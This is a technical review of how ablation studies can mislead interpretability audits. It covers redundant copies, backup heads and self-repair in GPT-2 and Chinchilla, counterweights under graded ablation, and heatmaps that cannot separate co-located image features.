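*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes earlier evidence that trained networks contain spare components. It reports that Michel and colleagues showed in 2019 that they could remove 70% to 90% of the attention heads in BERT with little loss of performance. It also describes a translation model with 48 heads, only 17 of which caused a substantial loss when researchers ablated them one at a time. The researchers then removed heads gradually, retesting the rest after each removal, and cut 79% of the attention parameters with almost no loss of translation quality.

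These measurements do not separate copies from unread components, because zeroing $h_1$ changes nothing in either Copies or Unread. Retesting after each removal reveals the difference, because once one copy is removed, the other becomes essential.

Later work looked for copies within circuits. The rule for copies is a logical OR, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) writes as $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x - y)$ for two inputs $x$ and $y$. The paper tested three search methods on a one-layer transformer with two heads, built to implement this gate, and none of them found both inputs.

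Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to sort a circuit's connections. Following the pattern Heimersheim and Nanda described, they label a connection OR if only denoising detects it, AND if only noising does, and additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing one OR connection barely changed the predictions, but this partly follows from defining OR connections as ones that noising doesn't detect. Better evidence is that the connections into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components that earlier research had found to do the same job.

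A search based on noising may keep one of two copies and discard the other, and the choice can depend on the order of the search or its random starting point. In their experiments on circuits with 1,000 connections for the name task, pairs of repeated searches differed in more connections with noising alone than with the combined method, by about 22 with one search algorithm and about 90 with another. Two audits of an unchanged network could therefore find different components, and someone comparing them could wrongly conclude that the network had changed.

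It is still unclear how common OR gates are. One algorithm found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones.

According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model by 2024. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It studied six neurons that help a model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel, and tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. It measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's, which is 0 when they are identical. With all six neurons in place, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

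The six neurons are not exact copies. Keeping only the strongest gave a divergence of 0.68, and adding one particular other neuron reduced it to 0.07. The work calls this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. Some of the neurons are in different layers, so a later one may also be partly a backup that responded to the loss of an earlier one.

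In other cases, heads look redundant only because the auditor records the model's answers and not their scores. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that receive both an image and text, and found heads that promote an answer based on prior knowledge when it conflicts with the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 of these heads together flipped many answers, and for 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone was not enough. Individual ablations still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which an auditor who recorded the scores would have seen. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the flips needed more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

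*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing a unit with removing a direction in a 12-layer language model, where part of each MLP computes graded versions of "A and B" and "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log loss. But removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

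Oskin plausibly attributes the contrast to redundancy, with each feature spread over many units. The result is good evidence that the model relies on those directions, but weaker evidence about the individual units, because ablating an unread unit would also have had almost no effect. Distinguishing a redundant unit from an unread one would require ablating the unit again after removing the others that carry the feature. The ratios also don't show the absolute size of the damage.

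### Two opposite meanings of redundancy

Ablating two components together as well as separately can show how they combine. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of backups, defines the interaction between two components as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. If we count a drop in the score as positive, the interaction in Copies is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. For an AND gate, where losing either input takes the score from 1 to 0, it is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. For Cancelling, it is $0 - 1 + 1 = 0$, because the units' effects add.

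Some researchers use "redundancy" for a negative interaction, the opposite of what exact copies produce. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Ablating two of its heads separately lowered the score by a total of 2.244, but ablating them together lowered it by only 0.732. The paper calls the pair strongly redundant, partly because the heads' outputs are similar.

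*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the same pattern in Geneformer, a network for data from individual cells. Ablating two related features together produced 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three produced 0.59 times the sum. The paper concludes that each feature is sufficient by itself, but the results fit better with features that depend on one another, or with an effect that levels off once the first removal has done most of the damage. If each feature were literally sufficient, removing one would have done nothing and removing the last would have done the most damage. This redundancy is less of a problem for a claim of disuse than copying is, because ablating a single feature already has a visible effect.

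Individual effects can also have opposite signs. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' individual effects. The group effect was positive in 90% of cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, and the typical group effect was about a tenth the size of the sum. The single-neuron scores were unreliable, since rankings from two halves of the data hardly agreed, but noise that was equally likely to be positive or negative would be unlikely to make every sum negative. The results suggest that cancellation is common, but not that any particular feature reaches the output through routes that cancel each other.

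### What the remedies cost and miss

Changing $s$ in the input tests Copies, Unread and Cancelling with the least compute. It takes one extra run and correctly shows in each case whether the output depends on the feature. Auditors need the alternatives below when they cannot change the feature alone or want to know which components carry it.

| Method, for $n$ components | Cost | What it can miss |
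|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature's direction | One run, plus labelled examples to find the direction | Copies in other directions or layers |
| Ablate every pair | $n(n-1)/2$ runs | Three or more copies |
| Ablate every group | $2^n - 1$ runs | Copies outside the $n$ components |
| Noise and denoise each component | $2n$ runs | Cases where any two of three are enough |
| Exact Shapley values | Up to $2^n$ runs | Whether losing one component matters |
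| Integrated gradients | About 50 gradient calculations | The same, and effects that depend on the baseline or path |

Removing a direction works well if the direction includes every copy. In Copies, subtracting the average activation for land from the average for water gives $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction takes the activation of a water photograph from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the score from 1 to 0. In Cancelling, the same edit leaves the score at $c$, which is also correct. But a probe can predict the background perfectly from $h_1$ alone, in which case its direction is $(1, 0)$. Removing that direction leaves the second copy in place, so the score in Copies doesn't change. This is another reason not to use a probe's weights to choose what to remove.

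Joint ablation needs no such direction, but the number of groups to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A layer with 8,960 neurons, like those in the study of cancellation, has about 40 million pairs. Researchers can reduce the number by testing only components with similar activations or known roles, but they may miss a copy they did not expect.

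Large joint ablations also cause damage unrelated to the feature, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with a control set that removes as much of the network's capacity. In Oskin's results, most of the joint damage was not specific to the fuzzy-logic units. Removing all of them from every layer increased the loss by 5.16 nats, while removing an equal number of ordinary units increased it by 4.63. Without this control, the 5.16 nats would look like strong evidence of redundancy across layers, because the increases from ablating each layer separately sum to about 3.5.

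Shapley values give every copy some credit, but they do not show how the copies combine. If the score were $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, each unit's value for a water photograph would again be ½, but zeroing one unit would lower the score by ½, whereas in Copies it leaves the score unchanged. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly argues that the size of a Shapley value has no clear interpretation beyond ranking variables. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious drawback when comparing a network before and after training.

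Catav and colleagues propose scoring a feature by the most it adds to any group, instead of by its average contribution. Each unit in Copies then scores 1, however many copies there are. Catav and colleagues designed this measure for data in which extra features never make prediction worse, so it would need adapting to networks like Cancelling, where adding a unit can lower the output. Computing it exactly can require testing every group. If an auditor tests only a sample of groups, the largest contribution found may be below the true maximum but never above it. A high score from a sample therefore shows that a component can matter. A low score may only mean that the sample missed the groups where the component matters, so showing that it can't matter requires an upper bound, which they derive for some cases.

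## Backup components that take over after an ablation

Some components contribute little or nothing on ordinary inputs and become active when an earlier component fails. In a small network of this kind, $s$ is again 1 for a water background and 0 for land, and

$$h_1 = s,\qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(s - h_1),\qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

where $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. The unit $h_1$ detects water, and $h_2$ supplies whatever part of the water signal is missing from $h_1$. On real photographs nothing is missing, so $h_2$ is 0 and the score $y$ equals $s$.

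Zeroing $h_1$ on a photograph with water raises $h_2$ from 0 to 1, which leaves the score at 1, so the total effect of the ablation is 0. If the auditor instead holds $h_2$ at its original value of 0, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the direct effect has size 1. Zeroing $h_2$ alone changes nothing, but zeroing both units lowers the score to 0. The total effects would be the same if the two units were simultaneous copies, but $h_2$ would already be at 1, so holding it fixed while zeroing $h_1$ would keep the score at 1.

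Changing the background from water to land lowers the score by 1, so the network as a whole uses the background on all four accounts. It is less clear whether $h_2$ uses the background while it is silent. For a photograph with water, the accounts give these answers:

| Does the unit use $s$? | $h_1$ | $h_2$, while silent |
|---|---|---|
| Information carried | Yes | No, because it is 0 on every photograph |
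| Difference made to the output | No, because $h_2$ compensates | No |
| Causation without difference-making | Yes, with $h_2$ held at 0 | No |
| Role in the computation | Yes | Yes, if the algorithm must also predict ablations |

Here $h_1$ is a preempting cause. Only a demanding version of the role account can count $h_2$ as using the background. The algorithm "return $s$", which includes no backup, predicts the score of every photograph but wrongly predicts that zeroing $h_1$ will lower the score. An auditor who wants to describe the network as it stands can reasonably say that $h_2$ is not using the background, but an engineer who plans to delete $h_1$ still needs to know about $h_2$.

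The result also depends on the direction of the patch. If the auditor patches $h_1 = 1$ into a photograph of land, $h_2$ stays at 0 and the score rises from 0 to 1. This backup can replace a missing signal but can't cancel a false one, so an auditor who patched in both directions would see that $h_1$ affects the score.

### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backups in a real language model, GPT-2 small, while studying how it finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". The margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other one, averaged 3.56. Three attention heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, did most of the final step by attending to the right name and copying it to the output.

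To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. They then measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again and found that some were now promoting the right name. They called the eight with the strongest effects backup name movers.

That label describes what the heads do after the ablation. Before it, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So unlike $h_2$, these heads are not silent before the ablation. The number eight also depends on where Wang and colleagues chose to stop.

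The discovery led them to a stricter test of circuits, which they call completeness. A circuit $C$ should not only perform like the whole network $M$, but also respond to ablations as $M$ does. If $F$ is the average margin, then for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the invented network, a circuit containing only $h_1$ gives the right score for every photograph. But zeroing $h_1$ lowers the circuit's score for water to 0 and leaves the network's at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' own circuit included the backups and did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. A search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even this closely studied circuit did not account for everything that can happen after an ablation.

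Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout is not necessary for backup behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the ablation's total effect on the score of the model's preferred next word with the layer's direct effect on that score.

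McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the output. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the preferred word. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

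They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, this change and larger contributions from other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was roughly proportional to what the ablation removed. This relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from the MLPs, mostly because they lowered the score less.

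Two toy networks from the same work show why this distinction matters. In both, a component $x$ copies an input $u$, and the output is $x$ plus a correction:

$$\text{Repair:}\quad y = x + (u - x),\qquad\qquad \text{Erasure:}\quad y = x - x.$$

(McGrath and colleagues write the repair as a rule that adds $u$ whenever $x$ is wrong, which gives the same result when $x$ is zeroed.) Zeroing $x$ does not change either network's output, even though Repair always outputs $u$ and Erasure always outputs 0. The same null result can therefore come from a network that relies fully on a feature or from one that does not rely on it at all. Changing $u$ in the input distinguishes them, because only Repair's output changes.

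In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then found both responses among the heads of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had noticed two heads that lower the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues showed that one of them, head 7 in layer 10, also suppresses words in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. Ablating the name movers makes earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

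The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation among later heads on the name task. The backups compensate differently. They attend to "Mary" less while the name movers are copying it, and ablating the name movers makes them attend to it more and so copy it more. They also seem to respond to a different signal. The residual stream direction that promotes "Mary" has some influence on the suppressing heads, but removing it from what the name movers send to the backups barely changed most backups' responses.

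### Partial and uneven repair

The name task and the factual prompts are both narrow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text of the kind used in training, in several families of models. For most of their models they used a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They defined self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the right token's score and the change in the head's direct effect:

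$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads contribute to few predictions.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but rarely enough to fully restore the right token's score. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the right token scored higher without the head than with it. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

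One cause involves no later component at all. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, then

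$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the right token scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and ablating the head rescales the remaining score by $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, less than half of the head's contribution. By a rough measure, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

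Another cause of compensation is that later MLP layers cancel part of what a head adds. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small sets of neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both and lowers the score by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the single most compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensated most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens.

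Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers copy names on other text without any ablation, which suggests that they don't exist only to compensate for failures. One explanation is that each layer corrects errors that remain in the answer after earlier layers, so a later head copies the name only if an early head hasn't already done so. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and note that some heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

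### Finding backups by removing the primary components

If a backup has no effect until something else fails, an auditor can look for it by causing the failure. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of primary components chosen by the researcher. It ablates every other component $u$ twice, once in the intact network and once with $\mathcal{S}$ already removed, and scores the growth in its effect:

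$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{after}}) - \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{before}}$ is the change in the network's scores from ablating $u$ in the intact network, and $d_{\text{after}}$ is the change from ablating it after $\mathcal{S}$ has been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ squares these changes and averages them, giving more weight to words to which the intact network assigns high probability and ignoring any shift that is the same for all words. In the invented network, with $\mathcal{S} = \{h_1\}$ and a plain square in place of $\mathcal{E}$, ablating $h_2$ has an effect of 0 while $h_1$ is present and 1 after $h_1$ is removed, so the score of $h_2$ is 1. A component whose output no later layer uses would score 0.

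Gong and colleagues prove that the second round of ablations is necessary in some cases. Their proof uses two components, $b$ and $n$, both with activation 1 in the intact network. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are not, and let the output be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is some change in the scores. The component $n$ does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant.

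1. In the intact network $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and neither does ablating $n$.
2. The gradient along $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$, and the gradient along $n$'s activation is also 0.
3. The two components therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and any score calculated from these three quantities must rate them equally.
4. Once the primary components are gone, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. Ablating $b$ now removes $w$ from the output, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

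An auditor who has tested every component of the intact network separately, by ablation and by gradient, may therefore be unable to tell a backup from an unused part. The proof does not cover other evidence from the intact network. On the name task, Gong and colleagues could identify the backups about as well by checking which heads tend to be active when the name movers are, or which attend to the right name. The second check requires knowing what the backups are for.

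In their version of the experiment, zeroing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads by conditional co-ablation and measured how often a documented backup ranked above a head that was not one. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact network and 0.5 for guessing. Its top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups.

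Several controls support this result. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking scored only about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. When they held layer normalisation fixed, the score rose to 0.983, so rescaling didn't produce the result. They also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, though the random result varied a lot.

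Completeness was measured by comparing how much the margin fell in the circuit and in the whole network when the name movers were removed. For a circuit without backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24, whereas adding random heads resulted in a difference of 0.50. With the documented backups, the difference was 0.30, so the method's heads did at least as well by this measure.

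The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of component, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models tested, the heads the method selected improved circuits more than random heads did.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued that later components already oppose the signal in the intact network, and that removing the signal lifts that opposition without switching anything on. Deletion tests only one altered value, so it cannot show whether a component switches on at a threshold or responds in proportion to the change in the signal. They therefore varied the signal by degrees.

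They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. Suppose a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. With midpoint $m = (a(x)+a(x'))/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, the dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

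$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's activation. Every ablation corresponds to some value of $\lambda$, which is its dose. If the normal and partner activations are 5 and 3, then $a(\lambda) = 4 + \lambda$, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4, far beyond the partner's −1. If they are 0.2 and 3, zero is a dose of about 1.14, so the ablation slightly strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. The dose of a zero ablation therefore depends on the pair's activations.

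At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later direction $r$ by replacing its activation with the one it takes on the partner statement. (The core on the partner statement received the mirror-image dose.) The contribution $E_r$ is how far this replacement lowers the margin in favour of the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, it approximately followed a straight line:

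$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component $r$ is called a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive, because its contribution shrinks along with the signal. It is called a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.33 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.73. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact network, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core has its partner's value, so the neuron goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it.

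Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other directions. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A slightly curved line predicted them better, so the linear law is an approximation. It breaks down at doses beyond −1.

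They then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten other heads in the documented circuit are in later layers, where changes to the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, which McDougall and colleagues had studied, was the strongest, with a slope of −0.89. The next strongest had a slope of −0.13.

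### Backups and counterweights

The dispute is partly about words, because a negative slope does not require a component to oppose anything in the intact network. The invented backup has one too. For a pair of photographs, one with water and one with land, the dose $\lambda$ sets $h_1$ to $(1+\lambda)/2$ on the water photograph. The backup supplies the rest, $(1-\lambda)/2$, and is 0 on the partner. Its contribution is therefore

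$$E(\lambda) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\lambda,$$

a perfect straight line with a slope of −½. Ahmad and colleagues' definition would class it as a counterweight, although it contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$. A unit that really does oppose $h_1$ in the intact network, such as $h_2 = -0.7h_1$, has the line $-0.7\lambda$. For a photograph with water, the two compare as follows:

| | Backup, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(s - h_1)$ | Opposing unit, $h_2 = -0.7h_1$ |
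|---|---|---|
| Score in the intact network | 1 | 0.3 |
| Change from zeroing $h_1$, with $h_2$ held fixed | −1 | −1 |
| Change from zeroing $h_1$, with $h_2$ free to respond | 0 | −0.3 |
| Change from zeroing $h_2$ alone | 0 | +0.7 |
| Change from zeroing $h_2$ after $h_1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Growth in the squared effect of zeroing $h_2$ | +1 | −0.49 |
| Contribution $E$ at the normal dose | 0 | −0.7 |
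| Slope $\gamma$ | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Conditional co-ablation thus gives the backup a high score and the opposing unit a negative score, but the slope is negative for both. Determining whether a component opposes the signal in the intact network requires checking its contribution at the normal dose, $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$.

A gradual response doesn't settle the question either. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, and the output of the documented backups grew by nearly the same amount at each step. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' claim that there is no threshold, but $h_2$ has no threshold either, since it replaces whatever fraction of $h_1$ is missing. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the alignment between the core's output weights and a later direction's input weights helps to predict the size of that direction's slope. This shows that the connection exists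 before any ablation, but the connection from $h_1$ to $h_2$ also exists before any ablation.

The two readings make different claims about what a component does in the intact network, and on the name task each seems right about different heads. Head 7 in layer 10 lowers the score of the right name and lowers it less after an ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. The documented backups do not fit the description so well. Gong and colleagues found that together they already added 0.57 to the margin directly in the intact network, and 1.68 once the name movers were gone. These heads were supporting the right name all along, so what the ablation released was a restraint on them, of the kind McDougall and colleagues had described. (Ahmad and colleagues measure total effects, so a head could still oppose the right name by an indirect route.)

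The other 133 heads, including the two suppressing heads, went from −0.77 to +0.39, a change of 1.16 compared with the backups' 1.11. On this measure, about half of the heads' compensation came from outside the documented backups, and much of that was due to weaker opposition.

The studies' results also differ for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, its slope was too small to distinguish from zero. But the interventions differed. Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues shifted two of them towards the other name and left the third free to respond. With different reference values, all ten reachable heads passed Ahmad and colleagues' test, so this head's failure in the main analysis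 is weak evidence that it isn't a backup.

A more direct test would raise the early component's activation above its normal level and record the later component's output. An opposing unit would counteract the early component more strongly, while a backup like $h_2$ would stay inactive. Ahmad and colleagues used doses from 1 down to −7, which weaken or reverse the signal but never strengthen it.

### What a small ablation effect means for disuse

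Suppose an auditor ablates a component that detects water and sees little change in the score. If a backup takes over, the ablation effect is too low as a measure of how much the network relies on the background. In the invented network, zeroing $h_1$ doesn't change the score, but changing the background from water to land changes it by 1. The direct effect is also 1, so it is the better measure of that reliance.

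With an opposing unit, the direct effect overstates how much the score depends on the background. Changing the background changes the score by 0.3, exactly as zeroing $h_1$ does, because $h_2$ cancels the other 0.7 on every photograph. If $h_2$ cancelled all of $h_1$, as in McGrath and colleagues' Erasure network, an ablation effect of zero would correctly indicate that the output does not depend on the background, even though $h_1$ has a large direct effect. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and complete self-repair is irrelevant or important but compensated for. In these examples, the answer depends on whether the later component supplies the feature by another route or only cancels the first component's contribution.

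The auditor can usually tell whether the network has another route to the feature by changing the feature in the input. If the score changes much more than it did under ablation, there is another route. If both changes are equally small, opposition is the more likely explanation. When the auditor can't change the feature alone, they can ablate the component and then test the others again, as Gong and colleagues do. Testing their 141 candidate heads this way took 283 runs per prompt, plus the original run.

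That method needs a good starting set of components. Ablation effects are a poor way to choose one, because backups can make the effect of ablating an important component small. Direct effects are more useful, at least for components in later layers. The method can still find backups when the starting set is imperfect. When Gong and colleagues added one unrelated head to the three name movers, the score for finding backups fell only to 0.92, and with four unrelated heads it was still 0.74.

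An ablation may also have little effect because it barely changed the signal, as with the neuron whose normal activation was 0.2. In GPT-2 small, replacing the two core name movers with their averages gave a typical dose close to 0, as intended. But for one of them, 40% of the pairs received doses below −1 or above 1, where the straight-line law does not apply. A claim of disuse based on ablation should therefore include how far the ablation moved the component from its normal activation, relative to the difference the feature makes.

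The distinction also matters when someone tries to remove a feature by deleting components. Suppose a company deletes the part of its résumé screener that detects the applicant's sex. If a later component only opposed that part, both influences disappear. If there was a backup, the screener keeps favouring the same applicants by another route. The company's test shows that the deletion barely changed the rankings, but it would show the same in both cases if the opposition had been nearly complete.

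## Features that occupy the same place in the input

Problems arise when several features occupy the same place in the input, which this report calls co-location. A bird's shape and colour are in the same pixels. A watermark can lie across a dog's face, and a chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung, can cross the lung a doctor needs to examine. A heatmap of such an image shows an auditor which pixels mattered, but not which of their properties did.

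### What a heatmap adds up

Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps, works on a late layer of an image network. Such a layer has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position of a coarse grid laid over the image. Let $A_k(p)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and let $\alpha_k$ be the gradient of the class score along that channel, averaged over all positions. The map is

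$$M(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big).$$

Summing over channels removes the information about which feature the network uses. Suppose one channel responds to an object's shape and another to its colour, and both have activation 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A network that uses only the shape has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the colour has weights (0, 1). Both produce a map that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the map would not change if retraining switched a network from using colour to using shape.

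Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) show the same thing in a trained network in *Right for the Right Concept*. They used handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in training (all nines had one colour, for example) but not in testing. A simple network got 100% of the training images right but only 23% of the test images. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, Grad-CAM marked the strokes of the zero. The network was relying mostly on the colour of those strokes, but a map centred on the digit would normally reassure an auditor.

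### Gray cubes and pointy noses

Stammer and colleagues then built a harder test, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In the version with three classes, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar confounder, the material of a small sphere, and the third has none. An ordinary image network scored 99.55% on held-out scenes with the same confounders and 70.34% on the test scenes. The grey-cube confounder accounted for most of the drop.

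They tried to correct the network by penalising any difference between its Grad-CAM heatmaps and an outline of the relevant objects. The heatmaps then clearly marked the right objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.77%, and the network still seems to have been using the colour. In a version with seven classes, the same correction helped more, raising accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, so correcting the heatmaps can sometimes help.

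Stammer and colleagues instead used a network with two parts. The first finds the objects in a scene and fills in a table of each object's shape, size, material and colour, and the second classifies the scene from that table. An attribution method can then score each cell of the table, so "gray" and "cube" get separate scores even though they describe the same pixels. These scores showed that the network relied on gray. When they penalised attributions that departed from the true class rules, test accuracy rose from 81.71% to 91.31%.

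A single instruction, never to rely on gray, raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to more than 83%. The average over all three classes rose by less than two points, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen. An instruction not to rely on one feature doesn't specify which feature the network should use instead.

This approach requires someone to choose the table's columns in advance, and the part that fills in the table learned from labelled objects. The table also explains the new network, not the original one, so it is little help to an auditor who has to judge an existing network.

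Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, give an example using two existing classifiers that share every layer except the last. One detects pointy noses in photographs of faces and the other detects big noses. Three attribution methods marked the nose for both classifiers, so nobody could have told from the methods' maps that the classifiers respond to different things.

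To separate them, Cohen and colleagues edited the photographs. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code $z$ and rebuilds it, lets them change a face while keeping it looking like a face. They move the code in the direction that lowers one classifier's prediction $f_b$,

$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b}{\partial z},$$

rebuild the image, and divide the change in a second classifier's prediction by the change in the first. A ratio of 1 means that the two predictions fall together. For edits that made noses less pointy, the ratio for the big-nose classifier averaged −0.86, so its prediction rose almost as much as the other fell.

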